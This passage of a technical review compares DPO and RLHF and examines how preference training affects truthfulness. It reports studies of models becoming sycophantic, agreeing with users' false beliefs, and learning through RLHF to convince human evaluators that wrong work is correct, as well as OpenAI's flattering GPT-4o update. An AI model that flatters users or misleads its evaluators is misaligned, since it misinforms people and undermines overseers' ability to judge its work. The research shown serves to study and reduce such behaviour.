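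Suppose training favours the answer "The capital is Canberra". This raises the probability of "Canberra" after "The capital is", and must lower the probability of other tokens in that position. One of them is "the", so "The capital is the city of Canberra" may become less likely even though it means the same thing.

Razin and colleagues wrote four answers that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained both kinds of reward to favour agreement. Both were perfect on the original answers. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models were still perfect, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2 percent of the time, far worse than chance. This is an extreme case, because the training data contained only eight different answers. The results on ordinary datasets are less extreme. They are averaged over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and random guessing would score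 0.5.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same dataset | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Paraphrases and translations | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| RewardMATH | Other mathematics | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

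The implicit reward did much worse on reworded answers and on new mathematics pairs, but it was 10 points better when the test moved from chat to mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not explain that advantage. Their result on UltraFeedback's own held-out pairs also differs from that of Lin and colleagues, who found no consistent gap on data like the training data. There is fairly good evidence that implicit rewards are worse at recognising a familiar point when it is reworded, but these mixed results do not support calling them worse in general.

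Another possible explanation was that an implicit reward is harder to learn because the same model must also generate good answers. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. A 1-billion-parameter model's implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3 percent of the time, slightly better than the explicit reward model's 98 percent, although the model couldn't generate a single correct route. This can happen because an implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed from the reference model. If a correct answer's probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion, its implicit reward is high, but the model will still almost never produce it.

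For the same reason, an implicit reward that ranks Canberra above Sydney doesn't show that the model will answer "Canberra".

### Likelihood displacement

DPO can also lower the probability of the answer the judges preferred, which researchers call likelihood displacement. In the earlier example, the probability of Canberra fell from 0.3 to 0.25 while the loss improved. Gopalan and colleagues cite work from 2024 showing that even a single training step can cause this.

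This again happens because answers share parameters. Suppose Canberra and Sydney both depend on an internal feature of the network, such as one that responds to well-known places in Australia, and Sydney depends on it twice as strongly. Weakening the feature may then be the easiest way to increase the margin. In the table below, each step multiplies Canberra's probability by exp(−1) and Sydney's by exp(−2), leaves the other answers' probabilities unchanged, and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. β is 1.

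| Step | Margin | Loss | Canberra | Sydney | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.86 |

Training does what the developer intended for one step. After that, the probability of "Canberra" falls too, and by step 3 the policy gives some other answer 86 percent of the time. The loss improves throughout, so a developer who watches only the loss would miss the problem. Logging the probability of the preferred answer is easy and reveals the problem immediately.

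RLHF has some protection against this. Its policy generates answers during training, so if it starts to produce "Melbourne", the reward model scores that answer and the KL penalty applies to the departure from the reference model. DPO's loss uses the reference model's probabilities only for the two answers in each pair, so it has no term for "Melbourne" unless some pair contains that answer.

Displacement does the most harm on factual questions, which usually have one right answer and many wrong ones, so probability lost from the right answer is likely to go to something false.

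### Unanimous labels and unbounded margins

If a fraction q of judges prefer answer A, the average DPO loss is lowest at a margin of log( q / (1 − q) ). This margin is 1.39 for 80 percent, 4.60 for 99 percent, and infinite for 100 percent. When a dataset has only one label per pair, the observed q is 100 percent for every pair, so the ideal solution gives the rejected answer zero probability, however large β is.

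An explicit reward model has the same problem, since its loss is also lowest when the preferred answer's lead is infinite. But once the reward is fixed, the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves. Suppose reward model training stops when Canberra leads Sydney by 3. With β = 1, the best policy for that reward multiplies the reference odds by exp(3), or about 20, which turns odds of 1 to 2 into 10 to 1. Further reinforcement learning does not favour higher odds. DPO has no separate step in which the KL penalty could act on a fixed reward, so only the learning rate and the number of training steps limit the policy.

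Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) in 2023 to deal with this. It replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one. Written in terms of the same margin, and leaving out a constant factor, it is

IPO loss = ( margin − 1/2 )²

The loss is lowest at a margin of 1/2 and rises again beyond it, so a single label can't push the policy arbitrarily far. If a fraction q of judges prefer A, the best margin is q − 1/2, which is 0.3 when 80 percent agree. β again determines how large a change in the policy produces a given margin.

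In the Australian example with unanimous labels for Canberra and β = 1, IPO multiplies the odds of Canberra over Sydney by exp(0.5), or 1.65. This raises them from 0.5 to 0.82, so the model still favours Sydney. With β = 0.1, the factor is exp(5), or 148, and the odds rise to 74. Bounding the margin limits both the damage from a wrong label and the benefit of a right one.

Neither IPO nor DPO was clearly better in experiments. Gopalan and colleagues found that models trained on UltraFeedback scored 31.7 percent on MMLU-Pro with IPO and 27.1 percent with DPO. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that DPO did better on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares chat answers. After a correction for length, DPO won 25.1 percent of comparisons and IPO won 20.4 percent.

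### The claim of conditional equivalence

Yang and colleagues make a stronger claim about DPO. They state that it optimises the same objective as RLHF if and only if the best RLHF policy gives each preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, this requires

log( π_ref(A|x) / π_ref(B|x) ) > −( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ) / β

The reward must be large enough to overcome any tendency the reference model has to favour B. Where it isn't, they argue, RLHF and DPO have "fundamentally different objectives".

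In the Australian example, if 60 percent of labellers prefer Canberra, β = 1 and the reference odds are 1 to 2, then Canberra's reward lead is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 and the log of the reference odds is −0.693. Since −0.693 is less than −0.405, the condition fails and the two methods should disagree.

The best RLHF policy multiplies the reference odds by exp(0.405) = 1.5, which gives odds of 0.75 to 1. DPO's average loss is lowest when the modelled preference is 0.6, which also means multiplying the reference odds by 1.5, so the ideal DPO policy has the same odds. Both policies still favour Sydney. Moving the DPO policy to even odds would raise its average loss from 0.673 to 0.683.

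The proof gets a different answer because its two halves treat the labels differently. To show that the methods agree when the condition holds, Yang and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so some labels favour the less popular answer. To show that the methods disagree when it fails, they use a loss in which every label on the pair favours A, so a larger margin is always better. Whether or not the condition holds, DPO's margin grows without limit if every label favours A, and DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if the labels follow Bradley-Terry proportions. The condition therefore doesn't determine whether the methods agree. Yang and colleagues concede in one appendix that the algebra behind DPO is valid in either case, and note in another that RLHF would also favour the worse answer.

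The condition does identify when training by either method will fail to reverse the reference model's preference. Yang and colleagues estimate that 45.5 percent of pairs in one dataset violate it for Llama 3 8B Instruct with β = 0.1. I don't think this figure means much. The average reward lead divided by β was 0.20, so the average lead was 0.02. In the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 0.02 means that judges prefer the better answer only 50.5 percent of the time. More likely, the reward model's scores were on a different scale. The reference model's log-odds had a standard deviation of 46.7. They are sums over all the tokens of long answers, so they probably reflect length and wording far more than quality.

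The practical worry about poor reference models has better support. Yang and colleagues deliberately damaged the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected answers from 20 to 40 percent of the dataset, then trained on the remaining pairs. DPO won 15 to 17 percent of the length-corrected comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, while their own method, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), won 24 to 28 percent. CPO requires an extra margin on each pair, which keeps the gradient strong for longer. But they didn't run RLHF from the same damaged models, so the experiment can't show whether RLHF would have done better than DPO.

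CPO also gives less protection than DPO against labellers' mistakes. Suppose 60 percent of labellers wrongly prefer Sydney, while the reference model gives Canberra twice the probability of Sydney. DPO's ideal policy still favours Canberra, by 1.33 to 1, but a large enough extra margin in CPO would put Sydney ahead. Whether training should override the reference model depends on which is right more often, the labels or the model.

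### Cases in which theory favours DPO

The cities example can also show the opposite. This time the policy can represent any distribution, but the reward model must give Canberra and Melbourne opposite scores and Sydney a score of 0. If most comparisons are again between Melbourne and Sydney, the reward model gives Melbourne about 1 and Canberra about −1. With β = 1, RLHF then produces Melbourne 67 percent of the time and Canberra 9 percent. DPO doesn't use this reward model, so with enough labels on every pair it recovers the true differences between rewards and produces Canberra 67 percent of the time.

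Shi and colleagues reached a general version of this conclusion in a 2025 analysis of the gap between RLHF and DPO: either method can perform better, depending on whether the reward model or the policy is less able to represent the judges' preferences. They also constructed a case in which explicit reward models need fewer labels, although Razin and colleagues point out that the case relies on unusual reward models and a specially designed method for fitting them.

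In practice the reward model and the policy often start from the same language model, so neither has an obvious advantage in capacity. The reward model has an easier output to learn, a single score, but RLHF then adds a second stage that can go wrong. Rafailov and colleagues point out that PPO's updates in this stage are noisy unless the algorithm subtracts a baseline from the reward. The natural baseline is β log Z(x), which nobody can compute exactly, so developers train another network to estimate it or use the reward of a human-written answer as a rough substitute. DPO needs no baseline because β log Z(x) has already cancelled. This may help explain why DPO beat PPO on film reviews even when PPO had the true reward.

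### What both kinds of reward leave out

All of these comparisons use the judges' preferences as the standard. "True reward" in this literature means the reward that generated the labels, which may have little to do with whether an answer is true. If most labellers wrongly prefer "Sydney", a more accurate reward of either kind reproduces their mistake more closely.

The choice of method affects how a mistake spreads. An explicit reward model that has learned to favour Sydney will probably favour it in any wording, for the same reason that it handles paraphrases well. Reinforcement learning will then apply that model's scores to every answer the policy generates. DPO ties the mistake more closely to the wording of the training pairs, but it may also make answers that no judge has seen more likely.

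## Does ordinary preference training make models more truthful or less?

Preference training on ordinary chat data tends to make models more truthful on questions where labellers recognise the true answer, and less truthful where they reward agreement or a persuasive argument. Post-training also makes a model's token probabilities a much worse guide to whether its answer is right, and preference training is part of the cause.

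### Early evidence of improvement

The best-known early evidence comes from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF and described in 2022. On TruthfulQA, a test of questions that invite popular misconceptions, InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, it made things up about half as often.

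One would expect this if labellers mostly reward accuracy. But the comparison with GPT-3 overstates the effect of preference training, because InstructGPT also underwent supervised fine-tuning, which by itself gets a model to answer questions.

Later tests were less favourable. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) took models aligned with general-purpose preference data and tested them for truthfulness, toxicity, stereotyping, machine ethics and privacy. They found that RLHF doesn't guarantee improvement on these measures and often has the reverse effect.

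### How a biased label becomes a biased policy

In the Australian example, the reference model's odds of Canberra against Sydney are 1 to 2. If 60 percent of labellers prefer Sydney and β is 1, training multiplies these odds by 40/60, giving 1 to 3. If β is 0.1, training multiplies them by (2/3)^10, giving about 1 to 115. The model then names the right city less than 1 percent of the time, down from about a third before training, even though 40 percent of labellers preferred it.

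Those labellers are mistaken about Australia, but labellers can also know the answer and still reward agreement. If they tend to prefer whichever answer matches what the user has said, collecting prompts from users on both sides of a question doesn't cancel the bias, because prompts from both groups teach the policy to agree. A test that asks only neutral questions will miss this bias.

### What preference data reward

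In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this bias in Anthropic's helpfulness data. They sampled 15,000 preference pairs and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They fitted a logistic regression to predict the labeller's choice from these features. It got 71.3 percent of held-out choices right, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

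With everything else equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, but the two features conflict when the user is wrong. GPT-4 labelled which answers were truthful, so its errors affect the result.

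Sharma and colleagues also found that five assistants of the time were often sycophantic. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 percent. When a user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. These models are long obsolete, but researchers still use the tests.

The regression doesn't distinguish sycophancy from agreeing with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had an AI grader assess both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The grader matched the majority verdict of three human labellers on 92 percent of 299 items. They applied it to Anthropic's data, to votes by users of the Chatbot Arena website, and to Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.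 The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
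| Invalid, moral | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets the most common result was a tie, and much of the preference for agreement concerns valid claims. This weakens the simple explanation that people like flattery and their labels reflect this. But Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, and even a dataset in which users are usually right may teach a model to agree in general, so it could then agree with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on these datasets, so they couldn't test this.

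### When training amplifies agreement

The effect of a biased reward also depends on the answers that the starting model produces. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the exact condition. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let p be the probability that the reference model agrees. Let m_agree be the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's agreeing answers, and m_correct the same average over its other answers, which correct the user. The best RLHF policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales, so it agrees with probability

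p′ = p m_agree / ( p m_agree + (1 − p) m_correct )

The denominator is the partition function Z(x). Subtracting p gives

p′ − p = p (1 − p) ( m_agree − m_correct ) / Z(x)

Training therefore increases sycophancy on this prompt if and only if m_agree is larger than m_correct. Under ideal conditions DPO ends with the same policy as RLHF, so the same is true of DPO. Shapira and colleagues use β for the reciprocal, so in their formulas a larger β means a weaker penalty.

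When the KL penalty is strong, the condition depends mainly on which group of answers has the higher average reward. When the penalty is weak, a few answers with very high rewards can determine the outcome. Suppose p is 0.2 and every correcting answer has a reward of 1. Nine in ten agreeing answers have a reward of 0, but the tenth is unusually eloquent and has a reward of 4. Correcting answers then have the higher average reward, 1 compared with 0.4. With β = 10, training lowers the rate of agreement from 20 to 19 percent. With β = 1 it raises the rate to 37 percent, and with β = 0.1 to practically 100 percent, so training can make a model sycophantic even when the reward model favours the truth on average.

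Shapira and colleagues infer from the factor p(1 − p) that amplification is negligible when the base model stays confident in its own knowledge regardless of what the user believes. This holds only if the difference in rewards is small compared with β. If the base model agrees with the user 1 percent of the time (p = 0.01), the reward for agreeing is 1 higher than for disagreeing, and β is 0.1, the trained policy agrees more than 99 percent of the time.

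They then trace the difference in rewards back to the labels. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one matter. For an ideal reward model, the average amount by which the agreeing answer's reward exceeds the correcting answer's equals the average log-odds that labellers choose the agreeing answer. Strong preferences affect this average more than weak ones. If labellers choose agreement 55 percent of the time in nine pairs and correction 95 percent of the time in a tenth pair, the average is −0.11, so correction gets the higher reward on average even though most labellers chose agreement in nine of the ten pairs.

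Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with a user's false belief above correction. They took questions from TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and similar tests, and added a user who held a false belief. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers endorsing the belief and 64 correcting it. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts.

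This difference predicted the effect of best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. A larger N led to more sycophancy on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned model it came from. The 30 to 40 percent figure is only a rough guide, because a policy may not produce the same answers without instructions. The figure also means that the reward favoured correction on most prompts, so the net effect of training depends on the mix of prompts.

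Sharma and colleagues had earlier found similarly mixed results. Best-of-N sampling with the Claude 2 preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) made answers less likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake. Reinforcement learning with the same preference model made the model repeat users' mistakes more often, and made its feedback on a text depend more on whether the user liked the text. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so earlier training stages probably contributed.

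Shapira and colleagues propose to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is

λ = β log( m_agree / m_correct )

or zero if this is negative. In the example with β = 1, λ is 0.85 and the rate of agreement stays at 20 percent. They proved that, of all policies that agree no more often than the reference model, this one is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy. It therefore sacrifices as little as possible of whatever else the training achieved. For practical use they suggest one penalty for all prompts with a false belief.

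The correction requires a way to recognise false beliefs in prompts and a way to detect agreement that still works when a policy is optimising against it. Both are hard, since a model can endorse a belief through selective framing. The correction also doesn't remove sycophancy already present in the reference model. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with the correction, but they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

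They also conjecture that labels are most biased when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, because that person may share the misconception. The Chatbot Arena result for invalid moral claims fits this conjecture, but the overall results don't, because the preference for agreement was slightly larger in Anthropic's data, where crowdworkers only played the part of the user.

### Persuading the evaluator

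A false answer can also win a comparison because it is well argued. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions and write programs, using an imperfect measure of correctness as the reward. Training made the models better at convincing human evaluators that their work was correct, but it did not make the work more correct.

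Wen and colleagues then repeated the training with a perfect reward, given to the question-answering model only for correct answers and to the programming model only for programs that passed every test. Correctness went up, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. Training did not reward the question-answering model for explaining its answers well, so evaluators often marked themselves as unsure. Approval and correctness can therefore each rise without the other, which makes approval weak evidence of whether a model is truthful.

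Sharma and colleagues tested how often a preference model and people choose a persuasive falsehood over the truth. They collected 266 misconceptions and compared sycophantic answers with true ones. To make the sycophantic answers convincing, they generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one with the highest reward. The Claude 2 preference model preferred these to a bare correction 95 percent of the time, which is partly reasonable because a bare correction isn't very helpful. It usually preferred corrections that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic answer 45 percent of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also mostly preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

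These crowdworkers were probably better judges than users who held the misconceptions would be. Collecting more labels of the same kind would not fix the hardest cases, but giving labellers sources and time might. A simpler measure also helped. When Sharma and colleagues began the conversation with a user's request for truthful answers, the same preference model picked less sycophantic answers. The model could apparently distinguish truthful answers from sycophantic ones, but gave that difference too little weight by default.

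### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

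Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update "introduced an additional reward signal based on user feedback", namely the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI said this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users who press these buttons are rating answers about their own beliefs or plans, so the added signal has the weakness that Shapira and colleagues expect when users judge answers to their own prompts.

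The checks before release had a similar weakness. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, testers had instructions to focus on tone and style, and some felt the model was slightly off. But users liked it in A/B tests, which compare two versions on different groups of users, and OpenAI released it. The users' reaction is unsurprising. In experiments reviewed in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and trusted sycophantic models more. OpenAI's account is the company's diagnosis of its own product rather than a controlled experiment, but it shows that testers and user trials can both fail to stop a bad change to the reward.

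Replacing users with an AI judge doesn't necessarily prevent sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. They asked Claude Opus to write a scoring rubric for each, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

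They used these rubrics to train Llama 3.2 3B with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and compares each one's score with the group's average. For each value, they also trained a model on a rubric that favoured the opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately on 39.9 percent of test prompts, compared with 36.9 percent for the models trained on the opposites and 37.9 percent for a neutral rubric. The rate was higher than for the opposite on all 20 values, and the difference was still growing. However, the difference is small for an experiment designed to find it, and 20 randomly chosen values gave differences in both directions.

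On the same test prompts, 14 chat models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Llama, agreed inappropriately at rates from 0.18 to 47.88 percent. Developers train nearly all such models on preferences, so preference training doesn't inevitably produce a high rate.

### Confident errors

Post-training can also make a model surer of its mistakes when the user expresses no opinion. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, report a case much like the Australian one. Asked for the capital of Saskatchewan, which is Regina, Qwen3 8B answered Saskatoon, the largest city, with a probability of 0.987.

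They compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, and defined a confident error as a wrong answer with confidence of at least 0.95. The last two columns of the table follow from their counts of right and wrong answers above that threshold.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Ratio | Confident answers that are right, base | Confident answers that are right, post-trained |
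|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1 | 96% | 75% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4 | 97% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7 | 97% | 89% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0 | 97% | 89% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8 | 96% | 77% |

The ratios are so large partly because base models seldom reach a probability of 0.95, whether they are right or wrong. The last two columns are more informative. When a base model was at least 95 percent confident, it was right about as often as that confidence implied. After post-training, up to a quarter of answers at that confidence level were wrong.

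The errors seem to be real and stable. Two annotators checked 500 of them and confirmed 493. When Huang and colleagues sampled new answers at a temperature of 0.7, Mistral repeated its wrong answer 68 percent of the time. This is a problem for methods that treat consistency as a sign of truth, including the confidence labels of Tian and colleagues.

It is less clear that these models are overconfident in a way that matters to users. Token probability differs from the confidence expressed in an answer's wording, and the prompts allowed only a name, with no room for a caveat. Suppose 60 percent of a model's evidence points to Canberra and 40 percent to Sydney. The model will get the most answers right by answering "Canberra" every time, which puts its token probability close to 1. Any training that rewards correct answers pushes in this direction. The loss of calibration still matters for software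 that uses token probabilities to decide which answers need checking, because many more errors will get through.

After DPO, the network still contains information about which answers are wrong. Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Mistral 7B. Given one confident correct answer and one confident error, the classifiers identified the error about 74 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the layer. The figures were almost the same after ten passes of DPO.

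### How much of the effect comes from DPO

A comparison between base and post-trained models combines the effects of supervised fine-tuning, preference training and the chat format, which marks where the user's message begins and ends. To measure the format's effect, Huang and colleagues also gave post-trained models the question without it.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, bare question | Share of the excess that disappears |
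|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 85% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 66% |

Dropping the format removed about half of the excess in confident errors for Mistral and well over half for the other two models. These results don't support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that changes to the weights account for most of the confident errors. The comparison is also confounded, because the base models were given two worked examples before each question and the post-trained models were given none.

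The counts are also inconsistent with those in the main comparison. Qwen3 8B has the largest ratio in that comparison, 35, but the smallest in this test, 10. Accuracy falls after post-training in the main results but rises in a breakdown by dataset. Confident errors increase in every version, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

Tülu 3, for which Ai2 released a model from every stage of training, allows a closer look. The base model is Llama 3.1 8B.

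| Stage | Confident errors | Confident and right, share of all questions | Confident answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 6.5% | 96% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 13.3% | 92% |
| DPO | 621 | 21.3% | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning | 852 | 24.6% | 87% |

Fine-tuning quadrupled the errors, and DPO accounted for the largest share of the increase, 363 of 789. DPO also made the model confident about many more right answers, which made up about five-sixths of the net increase in confident answers. Reinforcement learning continued the trend even though its rewards came from checks of correctness, so biased human labels can't fully explain it.

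Each stage of Tülu 3 used different data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the DPO loss. Huang and colleagues' training runs come closer to doing so. They started from the post-trained Mistral 7B, which made 1,615 confident errors, and trained it on 3,000 preference pairs with β = 0.1. One pass of DPO raised the count to 1,630 with pairs from UltraFeedback and to 1,718 with pairs from Anthropic's data, increases of 1 and 6 percent. With β = 0.2, the UltraFeedback pairs lowered the count slightly, to 1,595. Repeated passes do more harm. On a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a second pass raised the count from 102 to 132, or by 29 percent. A short run of DPO on an already post-trained model therefore adds few confident errors, and the jump from base to post-trained model is mostly not evidence about DPO.

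### Capping the margin

Because the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, repeated passes keep pushing on pairs that the model has already learned. Huang and colleagues propose to stop this with a cap, in a method they call bounded dynamic margin DPO (BDM-DPO):

BDM-DPO loss = −log σ( min( margin, M ) )

M = 3.8 exp( −H / log V )

H is the entropy of the reference model's distribution over the first token of the answer, which is higher when the model is less certain, and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The cap M is 3.8 when the reference model is certain and 1.4 when it gives every token the same probability. Once a pair's margin reaches M, the loss is flat and the pair has no further effect, whereas IPO would reduce a margin that was too large.

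The table shows confident errors for Mistral 7B over repeated passes through the same pairs.

| Passes | DPO | BDM-DPO | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 1,745 | 1,605 | 8.0% |
| 5 | 2,045 | 1,610 | 21.3% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 35.3% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 30.7% |

After ten passes, accuracy had fallen from 47.6 to 42.9 percent with DPO but had not changed with the cap. The cap clearly helps anyone who trains that long. But the headline reduction of 35 percent comes after eight passes, and recipes such as Olmo Hybrid's use one. After one pass, the reduction was between 2 and 11 percent across four starting models. A developer could get most of the same benefit by stopping early.

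Adjusting the cap to the reference model's uncertainty seems to add little. In a smaller test with 2,000 questions, DPO produced 153 confident errors, while a fixed cap produced 142 and the adjustable cap 138. The cap is also loose, since at β = 0.1 a margin of 3.8 lets the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one grow by a factor of exp(38), or about 3 × 10^16. That is more than enough to make a model certain of a short answer. With the cap, the average gap between confidence and accuracy still widened from 0.28 to 0.36 over ten passes, compared with 0.41 for DPO.

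The cap also does not depend on which answer is true. If the labels favour Sydney, BDM-DPO moves the policy towards Sydney just as DPO does, but stops sooner.

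## How can preference pairs be made to reward factual accuracy?

DPO trains a model towards the answers labelled as better, so the direct way to reward accuracy is to assign those labels by fact-checking. Tian and colleagues showed in 2023 that this reduces errors in short biographies and medical answers. Later work found that the result also depends on who writes the answers, which sentences the loss covers and whether answers that say less tend to be labelled as better.

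### Factuality tuning step by step

Tian and colleagues call their method factuality tuning. It needs a list of prompts but no human labels. For the biography task, they chose 355 well-known people, 296 for training and 59 for testing, and proceeded as follows:

1. Llama 1 7B writes ten short biographies of each person.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each biography into atomic claims, which are statements of a single fact, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951".
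3. Each claim gets a score, and the average over all claims is the biography's score.
4. Of any two biographies of the same person, the one with the higher score becomes the preferred answer. Pairs with equal scores drop out.
5. The target model first learns to imitate all the biographies through supervised fine-tuning, then trains on the pairs with DPO.

Ten biographies per person make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, so 296 people give 13,320 pairs before ties are removed. The medical task has 150 training conditions with six questions each, or 900 questions. Six answers per question make 15 pairs, which gives 900 × 15 = 13,500 pairs. These totals overstate the amount of distinct text, since the biography pairs draw on only 2,960 different biographies, each of which appears in up to nine pairs.

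The reference-based method uses FactScore, which gives a claim 1 if the person's Wikipedia article supports it and 0 if not. A version of Llama 1 7B specialised for fact-checking assigns these scores.

The confidence-based method scores a claim by how consistently a model answers a question about it over 20 attempts. GPT-3.5 writes the question, which has to be specific. "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could produce both "cello" and "basketball", which would lower the score even if the model always answered "cello" when asked about the instrument. Llama 1 7B generated the 20 answers in all the experiments, even when Tian and colleagues were training Llama 2, so the labels for Llama 2 reflected Llama 1's confidence.

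### Results from 2023

The table shows the average number of correct and incorrect claims per answer for Llama 2 7B, as counted by FactScore. Llama 2 Chat is Meta's RLHF version of the model.

| Model | Biographies: correct | Incorrect | Precision | Medical: correct | Incorrect | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.19 | 5.19 | 70.1% | 11.75 | 6.75 | 63.5% |
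| Llama 2 Chat | 19.03 | 6.41 | 74.8% | 9.63 | 5.50 | 63.6% |
| DPO, Wikipedia labels | 17.06 | 2.00 | 89.5% | 12.53 | 3.47 | 78.3% |
| DPO, confidence labels | 11.31 | 2.06 | 84.6% | 11.41 | 4.80 | 70.4% |

With Wikipedia labels, the model made fewer than half as many errors in biographies and stated more correct facts. Confidence labels removed nearly as many errors, but the model also stated fewer correct facts. Confidence labels were less reliable on medical questions, where they raised Llama 1's errors from 6.31 to 6.88 per answer.

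Factuality tuning also helped a model that had already been through RLHF. With preference pairs labelled using Wikipedia, Llama 2 Chat's average number of errors per biography fell from 6.41 to 4.06, and its number of correct claims rose slightly. Its medical errors hardly changed.

Tian and colleagues used FactScore both to label the preference pairs and to evaluate the trained model, so the model might have learned to exploit FactScore's mistakes. To test this, they paid people to check a sample of Llama 1's answers against the relevant Wikipedia articles. By the checkers' count, precision rose from 58.2 to 84.6 percent on biographies and from 66.2 to 83.8 percent on medical answers. FactScore showed a similar gain on biographies but overstated the gain on medical answers, at 27 points instead of 18. The human check is good evidence that the improvement was real, although it could not detect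 errors in Wikipedia.

The training also made sentences simpler and less conversational, and some biographies listed accurate facts out of chronological order. GPT-4 rated the tuned model as less conversational on 77.5 percent of 40 questions for Llama 1 and 65.6 percent of 32 questions for Llama 2. The labels were not based on style, but DPO raises the probability of the whole preferred answer, including any style that tends to accompany accuracy.

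### Why more accurate answers can make worse training data

It seems sensible to have a model with access to an encyclopaedia write the preferred answers. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried this in *FLAME*, using Llama 2 7B and biographies. A search system found relevant documents and added them to the prompt, a method called retrieval.

| Model | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Precision |
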